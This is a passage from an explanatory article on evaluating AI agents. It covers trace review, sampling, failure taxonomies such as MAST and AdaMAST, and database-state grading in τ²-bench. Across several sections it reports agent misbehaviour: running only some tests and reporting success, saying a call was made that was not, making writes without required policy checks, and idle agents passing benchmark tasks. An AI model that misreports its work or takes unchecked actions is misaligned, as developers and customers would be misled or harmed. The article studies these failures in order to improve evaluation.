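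Reviewers look for causes later, after the team has decided which problems to fix. hamel.dev argues that reviewers who put off diagnosis write better notes and get through more traces. An early diagnosis can also be wrong. If an agent books a tour for the wrong day, the model may have miscounted the days, or it may not have been given the current date. How I AI attributes one Nurture Boss failure to a system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) that did not include the current date. A note blaming the model's arithmetic would have misled developers. Reviewers should also record problems that are not the model's fault, such as the broken-up text messages, because they still affect customers.

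Husain and Shankar usually want one domain expert, often the product manager, to write the notes. They call this person a "benevolent dictator". Using one reader takes less work than using a committee and keeps the standard more consistent, but it doesn't show where a second expert would have disagreed. For large organisations and products that span several fields, they recommend using several readers and measuring how well the readers agree.

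They also want a person to write the first notes without a model's help. On Lenny's Podcast, Shankar predicted that ChatGPT would approve the virtual-tour conversation because it could not know that the building offered no such tours. A team could partly solve this problem by giving the model a description of the property. Their other reason is that early suggestions, even from a good model, can bias the reader, who may then overlook problems the model did not mention.

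### From notes to counted categories

For axial coding, Husain exported his notes to a spreadsheet and asked Claude to propose five or six categories, which included "capability limitations" and "misrepresentation". He rewrote several that he found too broad to act on. Shankar checks whether another person could use a category to label traces. She would not know what to put under "temporal issues", but finds "date formatting error" clear. Husain and Shankar recommend fewer than ten main categories. Strick van Linschoten adds in course notes that a reader should be able to say yes or no when asked if a trace has the failure.

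Husain then had Gemini assign each note to one of the revised categories, and edited both until the notes fit the categories. Shankar adds a "none of the above" option to reveal gaps in the list. The virtual-tour note, for example, could go under tour scheduling, but the agent's error was to describe a service that does not exist, and it could make the same error about other amenities, such as a swimming pool. None of the five categories Husain showed on the podcast clearly covers invented services.

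Husain found around 40 errors in about 100 traces. In the podcast demonstration, he counted 17 conversational-flow issues. *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* (Husain, 2025) reports that conversational flow, handoffs and rescheduling together made up over 60% of all problems. A team can use these counts to decide where to start, but may put a rarer failure first if it does more harm. Husain gives missed handoffs as a possible example.

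Nurture Boss's team also studied its assistant's date-handling failures, wrote tests for them and raised the success rate from 33% to 95%. The result shows that reading a few dozen conversations can uncover a large and fixable fault, but not how much the assistant improved overall, because the team measured its progress on the failures it had set out to fix. The article does not say how many conversations the percentages are based on.

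Some failure categories need no evaluator. If the prompt left out the fact that text messages cannot display formatting, adding that instruction may be enough. A code check that searches for stray asterisks also costs almost nothing to run. Husain uses an LLM judge to decide whether the agent should have handed a conversation to staff, because that decision takes judgement.

### What each way of sampling misses

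The traces a person reads determine which failures can get onto the list. Random sampling doesn't require a theory about where failures occur, and the resulting counts estimate how common each failure is in production. However, a small sample will probably miss rare cases.

A clustered sample takes traces from each of several groups, where the traces in a group have similar content. It is more likely than a random sample to include unusual requests, but its coverage depends on the features used for grouping. If a program groups conversations by their wording, it may put a double booking with the successful reschedulings, because the difference is in the database and not in the wording.

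Clustering can also distort how common each failure looks. Suppose voice calls are 2% of conversations and form one of ten groups. If the reader takes ten traces from each group, voice calls make up 10% of the sample, and failures specific to them look five times as common as they are. The reader can correct for this by weighting each group by its share of all conversations.

Targeted sampling means reading traces with a warning sign, such as a complaint, repeated retries, an unusual length or a flag from a classifier. This usually turns up more failures per hour but misses those that leave no such sign. For example, the customer who believed they had booked a virtual tour had no reason to complain during the conversation. Using a classifier also skews the sample towards the kinds of problems it can already detect.

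The revised method begins with a clustered sample and continues with targeted suggestions, so it is better for finding failures than for estimating how common they are. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) describes software that updates the categories while the person writes notes, checks earlier traces for each new pattern and uses the labels so far to choose which traces to show next. The advice on hamel.dev is to keep some random traces in every batch so that failures matching no known signal can appear.

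A product without users has no traces to sample, so Husain suggests generating requests by combining features, situations and types of customer. For Rechat, a company that makes software for estate agents, one combination was a first-time buyer searching for a property and getting several matches. A model turned each combination into a realistic request, and a test database ensured that searches meant to return nothing did so. Such requests can expose failures but not how often real customers would run into them.

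### How much the stopping rule can miss

Saturation is a reasonable signal that a reader has found the common failures. It is much weaker evidence about rare ones. If a failure occurs in a share *p* of runs, a random trace avoids it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent traces all avoid it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table gives the chance that a reader never sees the failure:

| Failure occurs in | 30 traces | 100 traces | 1,000 traces |
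|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of runs | 4% | under 0.01% | practically 0% |
| 3% of runs | 40% | 5% | practically 0% |
| 1% of runs | 74% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1% of runs | 97% | 90% | 37% |

Reading 100 random traces is enough to find most failures that occur in at least 3% of runs. A reader has to see a failure at least twice to recognise that it recurs, and a 3% failure has a 19% chance of appearing fewer than twice in 100 traces. The impression that nothing new is turning up is a less reliable sign that the list is complete, because even if a 3% failure is missing from the list, there is a 54% chance that none of the next 20 traces will contain it.

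The 30-trace column matters for the revised method because, after the first 30 traces, the coding agent mainly looks for failures like those the person has already described. hamel.dev still recommends reviewing at least 100 traces, but the remaining 70 or more help find unknown failures only if the person reads them in full or the coding agent picks out something unfamiliar.

A reader can estimate the chance that the next trace will contain a failure mode not yet on the list. If the reader records one result per random trace (a failure mode or "no failure"), the *Good–Turing estimate* of this chance is the number of failure modes seen exactly once divided by the number of traces. Five such modes in 100 traces suggest a chance of about 5%. A reader who has seen many failure modes only once should read more traces, even if the main categories have stopped changing.

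Reading more random traces soon becomes an impractical way to find rare and severe failures. Nurture Boss's assistant is supposed to hand legal disputes to staff. Suppose such disputes arise in 0.5% of conversations and the agent mishandles one in five of them. The failure would occur in 0.1% of all conversations, or about ten times a month if a company has 10,000 conversations in that time. A reader would need about 3,000 random traces for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

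If the reader instead searches the logs for words such as "lawyer" and "eviction" and reads 15 of the disputes, the chance of missing the failure falls to 0.8^15, or about 3.5%. The search may miss disputes where the customer used other words. It also works only if somebody has thought of the failure in advance, so a team should list the severe failures it can imagine and test for them, even if they haven't appeared in a sample.

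### How grading changes the criteria

The stopping rule also assumes that the reader's idea of a failure stays the same. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues found in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) that it often changes. They built EvalGen, a tool in which GPT-4 suggests criteria for a task and writes several candidate checks for each, either as code or as prompts for an LLM judge. Meanwhile, the user marks sample outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen selects the checks that agree best with those marks.

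Nine practitioners who had built language-model products tried it while thinking aloud. The researchers recruited them through a Twitter post and gave each up to 40 minutes to assemble a set of checks for outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model had extracted up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each of 100 tweets, with a sentence about each and no hashtags.

The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, and they changed those criteria as they graded. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*, and they saw two forms of it, each in five of the nine participants: wanting to add criteria after seeing a new kind of bad output, and reinterpreting existing criteria. For example, two participants began by failing any output with an entity that was not a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

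All participants had a criterion against hashtags, but if a tweet contained "#Nike", one wanted the system to leave Nike out altogether, while another wanted it to list Nike without the # sign. EvalGen gave both the same code check, which looked for the # character. The check agreed with the second participant's grades but not the first's. More grades would not have helped, because none of the candidate checks tested for what the first participant wanted.

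The participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the final checks agreed with their marks. Their ratings ranged from 1 to 6, with a median of 4. Shankar and colleagues attribute low confidence mainly to people still being unsure of their own criteria. One participant admitted giving a bad mark only to be consistent with earlier ones.

The study was small, and each participant had one session with a task that was not their own. It shows that criteria drift happens but gives little idea of how common it is or how long it lasts. The researchers doubt that more time would end the drift, since participants were adapting their criteria to what the model produced. Such changes do not always improve the criteria. A person who relaxes "all" to "most" may have realised that the original rule was too strict, or may have got used to the model's mistakes.

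Changing the definition of a failure makes earlier labels out of date. If someone reading traces decides at trace 60 that an unannounced call transfer is a failure, they need to recheck the first 59. Otherwise the count of these failures will be too low, and a judge tested against those labels will be marked wrong for applying the new rule correctly.

### Writing evaluators before or after seeing failures

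Practitioners disagree about whether to write evaluators before an agent has failed. Husain and Shankar generally advise against it. They argue on hamel.dev that a language model can fail in unlimited ways, so developers who guess at failures will write checks for problems that never occur. They also warn that reviewers with a detailed rubric can focus so closely on its items that they overlook everything else. They make an exception for constraints that are clear from the start, such as "never mention competitors".

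Anthropic recommends the opposite order, building evaluations for planned abilities before the agent has them. Two engineers can read the same specification differently, and writing a test forces them to agree on what success means. A team that waits may have to infer its success criteria from a system already in use. Anthropic also builds features that depend on what models may be able to do in a few months. When a new model arrives, the team can run tests that the current agent mostly fails and quickly see whether the feature has become workable.

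Anthropic and hamel.dev disagree less than they seem to. Anthropic also advises starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, and hamel.dev suggests querying the database for exactly one matching record to check that the agent created a contact as requested. Much of the dispute arises because "eval" is used both for a test of whether the agent achieved a goal and for a check that detects one particular kind of failure.

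Anthropic's argument is strongest for goals with a checkable outcome. Before launching Nurture Boss's assistant, its developers could have written a test in which a customer asks to move a tour and the calendar must then show exactly one tour, at the new time. That test would have caught the double booking even if nobody had predicted it. It would also catch an agent that cancelled the old tour without booking a new one. Writing tests in advance makes sense for rare, severe failures too, because a team that waits to see one in a sample may not see it until it has harmed a customer.

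Husain and Shankar's argument is strongest for qualities that people recognise only when they see them, and the EvalGen study supports them here. One participant who graded outputs first said that this had revealed rules that were not in the prompt. But eight of the nine participants were pleased that GPT-4's suggested criteria, written before they had settled on their own, reflected what they wanted. An early list can therefore be a useful draft if the team expects to change it. Nurture Boss's developers could have written in advance that the assistant should be helpful, but they probably would not have thought of customers who split one sentence across five text messages.

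## Ready-made failure catalogues and failure lists written by models

Reading traces by hand takes hours, and a team can save some of that time by using an existing failure taxonomy or having a model write one. In 2025, researchers led from the University of California, Berkeley, released MAST, a fixed catalogue of failure modes. In 2026, an overlapping team released AdaMAST, a program that writes a new taxonomy for each agent system, and tested it against MAST.

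### MAST's 14 failure modes

MAST, short for Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, covers systems in which several agents share the work, such as one that writes code and another that reviews it. Six experts studied traces from seven of these systems, on more than 200 tasks, and arrived at 14 failure modes in three groups. Here is one example from each:

- *specification issues*: an agent repeats a step that it has already completed
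- *inter-agent misalignment*: an agent ignores what another agent told it
- *task verification*: a reviewing agent approves work after an incomplete check

The experts developed the list through repeated rounds of labelling and comparison, and reached a kappa of 0.88. They had worked on the definitions together, so a team new to the list will probably agree less. The researchers also built an LLM judge to apply the list to traces in bulk.

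Other annotators have found multi-agent failures harder to label. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people independently labelled 536 failures using only four categories, any number of which could apply. Their agreement on the exact set of categories was 0.574, measured with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders. Exact matching is a strict test, so this figure is not directly comparable with MAST's. Agreement was lowest, at 0.374, for the category covering agents that repeated themselves or stalled, and the researchers wrote an explicit decision rule for it.

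### Failures outside the catalogue

A fixed list of failures reflects the systems its makers studied. The agents studied for MAST shared a workspace and a common process. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) maps the failures of agents with separate owners and private data onto MAST. Some of these failures have no counterpart in MAST, such as when no agent discovers that another has the ability a task needs. Three MAST failure modes, including loss of the conversation history, also do not arise when each agent keeps its own record.

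In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) found MAST too focused on reasoning and coordination. They wrote their taxonomy by hand at Patronus AI and added failures of the surrounding software, such as a rejected login or a service that refuses further requests. Four experts used it to label 841 errors in 148 traces of agents that researched questions or fixed bugs. In one trace, an agent wrote that it would call a search agent, but its code only printed the request.

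TRAIL is more useful as a set of labelled examples than as a guide to how common each failure is, because Deshpande and colleagues gave the bug-fixing agent extra constraints to provoke errors. For example, they limited the length of its output, and an agent without that limit could not have broken it.

### How AdaMAST writes a taxonomy

Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, argue that no general catalogue can anticipate failures that depend on an agent's role or subject. For example, a maths agent may stop halfway through a derivation and give an intermediate number as its answer. AdaMAST looks for such failures in the system's own traces:

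1. A model reads a sample of traces and describes the subject, the agents' roles and common errors. An ordinary program also searches for signs of trouble, such as loops, refusals and cut-off output.
2. The model proposes failure modes in three groups: problems with the software around the agents, problems with a particular role, and errors specific to the subject. Some ideas come from the model's general expectations, but it keeps them only if the traces support them.
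3. The model merges duplicates, rejects unsupported entries and fills gaps. Over 203 runs of this process, the median list shrank from 24 failure modes to 20.
4. Four model annotators label five traces held back for this purpose. They look for errors separately and keep those that at least two of them found. They then assign each error to a group and a failure mode, and discuss disagreements.
5. AdaMAST accepts the taxonomy if the annotators' average kappa reaches 0.75 and a separate coverage score reaches 0.70. Otherwise it merges, adds or relabels failure modes and tries again, for up to five rounds.

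Nobody writes an entry or labels a trace by hand. A typical draft takes 17 model calls, plus any repairs and the annotation rounds.

### Agreement among the four annotators

Cemri and colleagues state that the agreement test shows that a taxonomy is used consistently, but not that its failure modes are correct. For example, four models that had not been told that Nurture Boss's building has no virtual tours could all approve that conversation and agree perfectly. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the extreme case of two graders that pass every output and so always agree.

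High agreement between AdaMAST's model annotators did not indicate high agreement with TRAIL's expert labels. After one round of discussion, pairs of the models agreed on detailed failure categories with kappas between 0.59 and 0.79, but none of the four models exceeded 0.34 against the experts. Some of this gap comes from translating AdaMAST's failure modes into TRAIL's categories, which do not match exactly.

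The threshold of 0.75 is also easier to reach than it sounds. It applies to broad failure areas, so two annotators can meet it while choosing different failure modes within an area. The annotators also share decision rules that accumulate from round to round. Five traces are a small sample, so a taxonomy can pass by chance. If it had a 20% chance of passing in any one round, it would have a 67% chance of passing at least once in five rounds, even if the edits between rounds improved nothing.

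Models that label traces independently can agree much less. In *BenchTrace* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each assigned failure modes to errors that both had found. Their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.23 to 0.64 across six tasks. Human experts settled the conflicts.

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) reports that a person and a model agreed on the names of failures with kappas of 0.72 and 0.81 in two datasets, but treats this only as supporting evidence. A second person labeled 280 items without seeing the earlier labels or the model's output.

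### A match with experts on broad areas

Cemri and colleagues used TRAIL to check whether AdaMAST's failure modes correspond to errors that people recognise. AdaMAST generated 29 failure modes from 117 of TRAIL's traces without access to the experts' labels. Four models then labelled the traces with TRAIL's 20 categories and, separately, with AdaMAST's list. Their agreement with the experts, measured by kappa, was 0.516 with TRAIL's categories and 0.682 with AdaMAST's.

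Surprisingly, the models came closer to the experts when they used a vocabulary the experts had never used. This may be because AdaMAST's entries describe more specific errors, which a model may find easier to spot. Where TRAIL has "incorrect problem identification", AdaMAST has separate entries for confusing two entities, using the wrong date and filtering a table incorrectly.

The result holds only for three broad areas: reasoning, planning and system execution. Across TRAIL's 20 categories, the panel's kappa was about 0.34, even with a more elaborate labelling procedure. The 0.682 also depends on treating a failure area as present if any one of the four models reported it. Requiring two models lowers the figure to 0.500, and requiring three lowers it to 0.307. Cemri and colleagues give no such breakdown for TRAIL's vocabulary, so its disadvantage might be larger or smaller under a stricter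 rule.

A separate comparison supports generating a list for each domain. Cemri and colleagues measured the overlap between AdaMAST's taxonomies for six domains using the *Jaccard index*, which is the number of failure modes two lists share divided by the number of different failure modes across both. The mean was 0.14, which is about the overlap two lists of 20 would have if they shared five failure modes (5 / 35).

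General problems such as loops and badly formatted answers recur much more widely. When the researchers reduced each taxonomy to a fixed set of these problems, the overlap rose to 0.50. A fixed catalogue can therefore cover many of the failures that different agents share. It is less likely to include a science answer that breaks a physical law or a poor negotiating position in a simulated market.

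### One more bug fixed in 50

A more specific list is worth generating if it helps someone improve the agent. Cemri and colleagues tested this on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 software bugs. At set points, the coding agent paused, reviewed its recent work and tried to repair any problems. The versions of the agent differed in what guided this review:

| Guide for the review | SWE-agent with GPT-5, 50 attempts | Claude Code with Haiku 4.5, 150 attempts |
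|---|---|---|
| No added review | 25 fixed (50%) | 96 fixed (64.0%) |
| Free-text reflection | 30 fixed (60%) | Not tested |
| MAST | 34 fixed (68%) | 101 fixed (67.3%) |
| AdaMAST | 35 fixed (70%) | 106 fixed (70.7%) |

SWE-agent fixed 70% of the bugs with AdaMAST and 68% with MAST, a difference of one bug in a single run. A 70% success rate on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so the result does not show which list is better. SWE-agent fixed four or five more bugs with either list than with free-text reflection, which is suggestive but also comes from one run. With Claude Code, AdaMAST's lead over MAST was five fixes in 150 attempts.

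AdaMAST also had an advantage over MAST because it generated its list for SWE-agent from earlier runs on the same benchmark. A team improving an agent on its own recurring tasks would have this advantage too, but the experiment gives little evidence of how well the list would work on new tasks.

The comparison on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, is larger. A program repeatedly rewrote a team of agents in response to descriptions of their failures. The final version guided by AdaMAST solved 91.9% of 655 problems not used in the search, compared with 89.5% for MAST and 87.9% for free-text reflection. Each figure again comes from one search, so a lucky change during that search could have produced much of the gap.

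In another test, the contents of the list made little difference. Cemri and colleagues used AdaMAST's failure modes to pick the best of five recorded attempts at command-line tasks. For one agent, the selected attempts succeeded 73.0% of the time with a taxonomy generated for those tasks and 74.2% with one generated for competition maths. The selection program also used general signals such as error counts, which probably influenced its choices more than the taxonomy did.

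These experiments give a team reason to try a named list of failures, and MAST already exists. They offer much weaker evidence that a generated list will raise an agent's success rate more than MAST does. The generated entries may still be more useful to a developer, because it is easier to work out a fix from "reported a partial test run as a success" than from "incomplete verification".

### Automated grounded theory and the case for human notes

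Lu, Yu and colleagues automated the method behind Husain and Shankar's open and axial coding in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026). Their program, AutoTraceGT, uses one model to label each trace with short phrases tied to particular steps and quotations. A second model groups the phrases from a batch of traces into categories. A third compares these with the categories from earlier batches, then adds, merges or splits categories. The program stops when two batches in a row bring few new categories.

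Lu and colleagues compared the results with lists that experts had compiled for three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Experts' failure modes recovered | Traces where the list covers the expert's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 75.0% | 82.4% |
| GAIA (research questions) | 73.7% | 58.0% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 90.9% | 87.9% |

AutoTraceGT recovered most of the experts' categories, but for 42% of individual failures on GAIA, it produced nothing that matched the expert's explanation. GPT-5-mini wrote the lists and GPT-5, a related model, judged the matches, so lenient judging could have inflated the scores.

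The program also found patterns missing from the experts' lists. In some GAIA traces, the agent announced a change of plan but never carried it out, much like the broken promises Husain found at Nurture Boss.

Lu and colleagues also checked how stable the lists are, which the AdaMAST study did not do for its overlap figure. Lists from repeated runs with the same model and trace source were significantly more alike than lists from different models or sources, so chance variation in how a model names failures does not fully explain the differences between lists.

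AutoTraceGT's stopping rule is harder to rely on. The third model is told to merge new categories into existing ones whenever they fit, which by itself reduces the number of additions. The rule also has the same weakness as saturation in manual reading, because common patterns usually settle before rare failures appear. Stopping then gives up a large advantage of automation, since a program could go on to read thousands of traces.

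Husain and Shankar advise that a person should write the first notes. They are concerned that a model may lack knowledge of the business and that its suggestions may bias the reader. The benchmark results do not settle either concern. Models can evidently find most of the common failures on public benchmarks, but the task there usually states what a good result requires.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) guarded against this kind of bias. Three annotators described what had gone wrong in each of 200 failed traces before they saw the taxonomy. The researchers then matched the descriptions to the taxonomy to measure its coverage.

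A product team could do the same on a smaller scale. Its domain expert would write notes on 30 traces while a model generates a list of failures from a larger set. Notes that fit no entry would reveal gaps in the list, and the expert could then look for any listed failures missing from the notes. This keeps the expert's first reading independent and still uses the model to search more widely.

### Failure modes in successful runs

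A trace can contain a listed failure even though the agent completed the task. Cemri and colleagues had a judge label 150 runs from their Claude Code experiment, of which 34% had failed to fix the bug. In 61 runs, the agent ran only some of the tests and reported overall success. Of these, 41% had failed, slightly more than the 34% overall. In 12 runs, the agent changed files unrelated to the bug, and 11 of those runs had failed.

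A team that ranked failure modes by frequency would start with the partial test runs. A team trying to raise the success rate might do better to start with the unrelated changes, although there are only 12 cases and they do not show that those changes caused the failures. Misleading test reports still matter to a developer who relies on them, even when the bug is fixed.

Asking a judge to work through a list of failure modes can make it predict failure too often. In another AdaMAST experiment, models predicted whether an agent had solved a maths problem. When they had to check every failure mode before answering, their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on successes and on failures) fell by 0.13 to 0.24. They found real flaws in the agent's work and predicted failure even when the agent had reached the right answer. A list of failure modes is therefore better for explaining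 failures than for deciding whether a run failed.

An evaluator also has to label successful runs to find out which errors matter for the outcome. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* compared failed traces with 500 correct ones, using an annotator that was not shown the outcome.

### Labelling with rules and a judge in LoLBench

Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Lolbench*, divided the labelling itself between code and a model. Their benchmark, LoLBench, asks coding agents to make 100 large changes to established software, each based on a written proposal. The best of 28 agents completed 14. To explain the failures, the researchers defined 24 failure modes. Fixed rules detect 18 of them from the agent's logs, and an LLM judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, assigns the other six. The table shows five examples:

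| Failure mode | Grader | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No test after the final edit | Rule | The last edit comes after the last test run |
| Relevant change omitted | Rule | The agent read a file that the reference solution changes, but left it as it was |
| Missing cross-module context | Rule | The agent edited only some of the files that the reference solution changes |
| Missed constraint | Judge | The agent overlooked a condition stated in the proposal |
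| Flawed plan | Judge | The agent's approach cannot meet the requirement |

The judge sees the task and the agent's visible steps, but not the reference solution or the outcome. If it knew that a run had failed, it might look for a misunderstanding to blame. It must cite the steps that support each verdict, and Peng and colleagues discard verdicts with low confidence or no valid citation.

A failed run often has several failure modes, so the researchers divide one point among them to keep runs with many labels from dominating the totals. High-confidence labels have a weight of 1 and medium-confidence labels 0.6. If a run has two high-confidence labels and one medium-confidence label, each high-confidence label gets 1 / 2.6, or about 0.38, and the medium-confidence label gets about 0.23. The weights are a convention and do not measure how much each error contributed to the failure.

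For Claude Code with Opus 5, the six failure modes checked by the judge received 13.1 of 80 points, and the 18 checked by rules received 66.9. This does not show that misunderstandings are rare, because a rule applies whenever its condition holds, while the judge is instructed to be conservative and to report no error if the agent's understanding looks adequate.

Missing cross-module context was the largest single failure mode, with an average of 30 points per agent. The rule reliably detects that an agent left some files unchanged, but it cannot establish that missing context was the cause. The reference solutions change 65 files on average, so almost any unfinished attempt will miss some. The agent may have failed to find the files, run out of time or chosen a different design, which LoLBench's tests deliberately allow.

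An experiment by Peng and colleagues provides better evidence for the diagnosis. They gave three agents a list of files and a description of the programming interfaces, both taken from the reference solution, and the agents' success rates rose by 16 to 22 percentage points. This suggests that finding the right places to edit was a serious obstacle, although the interface descriptions also told the agents more about what to build.

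The judge's most common labels may partly reflect its prompt. The prompt highlights statements in which an agent narrows the task, and instructs the judge to treat a deliberately partial solution as misjudged scope and usually as a flawed plan. Misjudged scope was the most common misunderstanding, alone or tied, for 27 of the 28 agents, and flawed plans accounted for nearly all planning failures. Agents may well cut large tasks short this often, but the labelling procedure does not compare the judge's labels with human labels. A team that adopts it should therefore have people label a sample of runs before acting on the ranking of failure types.

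## Checking the database state an agent leaves behind in τ²-bench

An evaluator has to know whether a trial failed before a list of failure modes can help explain why. If the agent's job was to change a database, a program can often find out by inspecting the database afterwards. *τ²-bench*, released in 2025 by Barres, Dong and colleagues as a successor to *τ-bench*, grades customer-service agents largely in this way. Other researchers have since compared its grades with those given by people, LLM judges and a much simpler program, and looked for failures that leave the database in the right state.

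### A simulated customer and a reference database

In each trial, the agent works in customer service for an airline, a shop or a phone company. A second language model plays the customer, following written instructions about what the customer knows and wants. The agent receives a policy document and a set of tools. The airline database holds 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and the agent has six tools that read it and six that change it. A tool call that changes the database is a *write*.

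When a conversation with the airline or the shop ends, a program compares the database with a reference state, which is what the database would contain after the correct writes. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) explains that the agent must also have told the customer any essential information, such as a flight time.

Suppose a customer wants to cancel one of two reservations. The agent may ask for the reservation number or look it up, and it may explain the refund in any words. It passes if it cancels the right reservation, changes nothing else and gives the customer the required information. An agent that cancels the other reservation, cancels both or alters a passenger's name fails because the database then differs from the reference, so the evaluator doesn't have to list the possible wrong results.

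This comparison needs a task with a single correct final state. In the airline and retail tasks, the simulated customer's wishes are meant to be so detailed that only one solution fits. If the customer would take any morning flight under $300, the task would need several reference states. The phone-company tasks instead test conditions, such as whether the customer's phone has service, so different final states can pass.

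Barres and colleagues build the phone-company tasks from small faults, such as a phone left in airplane mode. Each fault comes with the tool calls that fix it and a test that checks for the repaired state. A program runs the reference solution for each task and checks that the task passes only once every fix is in place. This rules out tasks that an agent could pass by doing nothing.

### Passing by doing nothing

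An agent that does nothing could pass many tasks in the original *τ-bench*. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that in 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks, the user asks for something the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct final state for these tasks is an unchanged database, so an agent that returned only empty responses passed them all. It scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%.

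Refusal tasks are still worth having. An agent that handled all of them correctly would have scored at least 38%, so the GPT-4o agent must have failed some, probably by making changes that the policy forbade. But averaging them with tasks that require a database write gives an idle agent a respectable score. An evaluator can avoid this by scoring the two kinds of task separately and publishing the idle agent's score as a baseline.

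The check on what the agent tells the customer had another loophole. In 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, the program searched the agent's replies for text copied word for word from the database, so an agent that printed the whole database would have passed these tasks too.

Zhu and colleagues turned such findings into a checklist. For state comparisons, they recommend that the reference include every state a successful agent could reach, and that the program also check for side effects in records unrelated to the task. They also want the correct state to be complex enough that an agent can't reach it with a trivial change.

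### Good work marked wrong

A state comparison can also reject good work. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench after finding a loophole in the policy that gave the customer a better result than the reference solution. People could reasonably disagree about whether it should have failed, since the airline might have preferred its own reading of the policy. But an evaluator who saw only the failing grade would probably conclude that the model could not handle the booking.

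The simulated customer also causes false fails. Barres and colleagues had two people review each conversation in a set where GPT-4.1 played both the customer and the agent. The simulated customer made at least one mistake in 47% of airline conversations, 40% of retail conversations and 16% of phone-company conversations. Most of the mistakes were harmless, but some made the task impossible in 13% of airline, 12% of retail and 6% of phone-company conversations, for instance because the customer asked for something that contradicted its goal.

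No agent can pass such a trial. If these mistakes occurred in 13% of airline trials at random, a perfect agent would pass 87% of trials and have a pass^4 of 0.87^4, or about 57%. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower rate of mistakes in the phone-company tasks to the simulated customer's tools. The customer there can look up the state of a simulated phone, so it has less to make up.

### Skipped checks behind a correct result

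An agent can reach the correct final state by luck. The airline's policy lets customers cancel within 24 hours of booking. In some τ²-bench trials, a customer says they booked that morning, and the agent cancels the reservation without looking up the booking date. The customer is telling the truth, so the database ends up in the correct state and the trial passes. If the customer had lied, the cancellation would have violated the policy.

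Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) built a detector for such cases in *Near-Miss*. It uses *guard code*, which a language model writes from the policy document. Guard code looks up the relevant facts and checks whether the policy allows a write. After a trial, the detector reruns this code for each write and records which lookups it needs. It then searches the trace before the write for each of these lookups, or for another that would have given the agent the same information. If it finds neither, the agent acted without knowing whether the write was allowed.

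The researchers ran six models four times on each of 50 airline tasks, using a corrected version of the benchmark. Depending on the model, the agent reached the right final state without making a required check in 8% to 17% of the trials with at least one write. Im, whose study appears below, cites this result as 8 to 17% of writes violating policy. But the figure counts trials rather than writes, and in these trials the agents met the policy's conditions by chance.

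Counting individual writes gives higher numbers. In trials that passed, a plain agent in *PolicyGuide* (2026) skipped a required lookup before 25.4% of its airline writes and 47.6% of its retail writes. The two studies used different tasks and denominators, so the gap does not mean that agents began skipping lookups more often.

The near-miss detector is a code check that can be wrong. One researcher labelled about 400 trials by hand, and a search program written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched every label. A search program written by GPT-5.1-Codex also found all the near misses, but about 60% of its flags were false alarms. Rabinovich and colleagues used the same trials to choose the better program, so its perfect score may overstate its accuracy on other trials.

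Agents skipped the check on a flight's status more often than any other check, and the researchers had added the tool for it to the benchmark. Agents could also get the status from a flight search, so the new tool alone doesn't explain the finding. They could still skip the check at a different rate on the unmodified benchmark.

### Im's comparison of four graders

Im tested how far other graders can replace the comparison with a reference state, which a live service usually lacks. Agents running GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini worked through 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks, with 24 trials per task, or 2,160 in all. Four graders scored every trial:

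- *state scoring*, the benchmark's own comparison with reference data
- an LLM judge, GPT-4.1 mini, which read the conversation and the tool calls
- the same judge with the policy document added to its prompt
- a *write rule*, which compares whether the task called for a write with whether the agent made one

The write rule calls no model and gives one of four verdicts:

| | Agent made a write | Agent made no write |
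|---|---|---|
| Task calls for a write | Correct action (pass) | Missed action (fail) |
| Task calls for no write | Premature commitment (fail) | Correct refusal (pass) |

The judge without the policy gave stable verdicts, as described earlier, but they matched state scoring on only 56.2% of trials. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 trials that state scoring failed, and failed only 17 that state scoring passed.

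To find out which grader was right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 trials without seeing any grader's verdict or the reference data. For each trial, they judged separately whether the agent handled the request correctly, followed the policy, and made the right decision about writing to the database. Their first independent answers agreed with a kappa of 0.69 on the request and 0.48 on the write decision. On the policy, kappa was about 0.31 even after they clarified the criterion. They settled the remaining disagreements by discussion.

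Im then weighted the results to represent all 2,160 trials. State scoring agreed with people about whether the agent handled the request correctly in 81.8% of trials, compared with 76.6% for the write rule, 62.2% for the judge with the policy and 58.4% for the judge without it. State scoring gave false passes in 7.0% of trials and false fails in 11.2%. The judge without the policy gave false passes in 39.9% of trials and false fails in 1.8%. People found about 43% of trials wrong, and this judge caught only about 8% of those.

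None of the four graders was much use for detecting policy violations. Labelling every trial "compliant" would have matched the human labels on 68.8% of trials, and all four graders scored below that. The two people also had trouble agreeing on this question, so readers can conclude little from how the graders ranked on it.

### Stronger judges and forbidden writes

In 11 of the 120 labelled trials, the agent changed the database when it should have refused. The judge passed all 11, with or without the policy. One possible excuse was that Im had shortened long traces to fit a limit, so the judge might have missed the evidence. Im therefore repeated the test with complete traces and added two stronger judge models. The table compares these judges with the write rule and state scoring:

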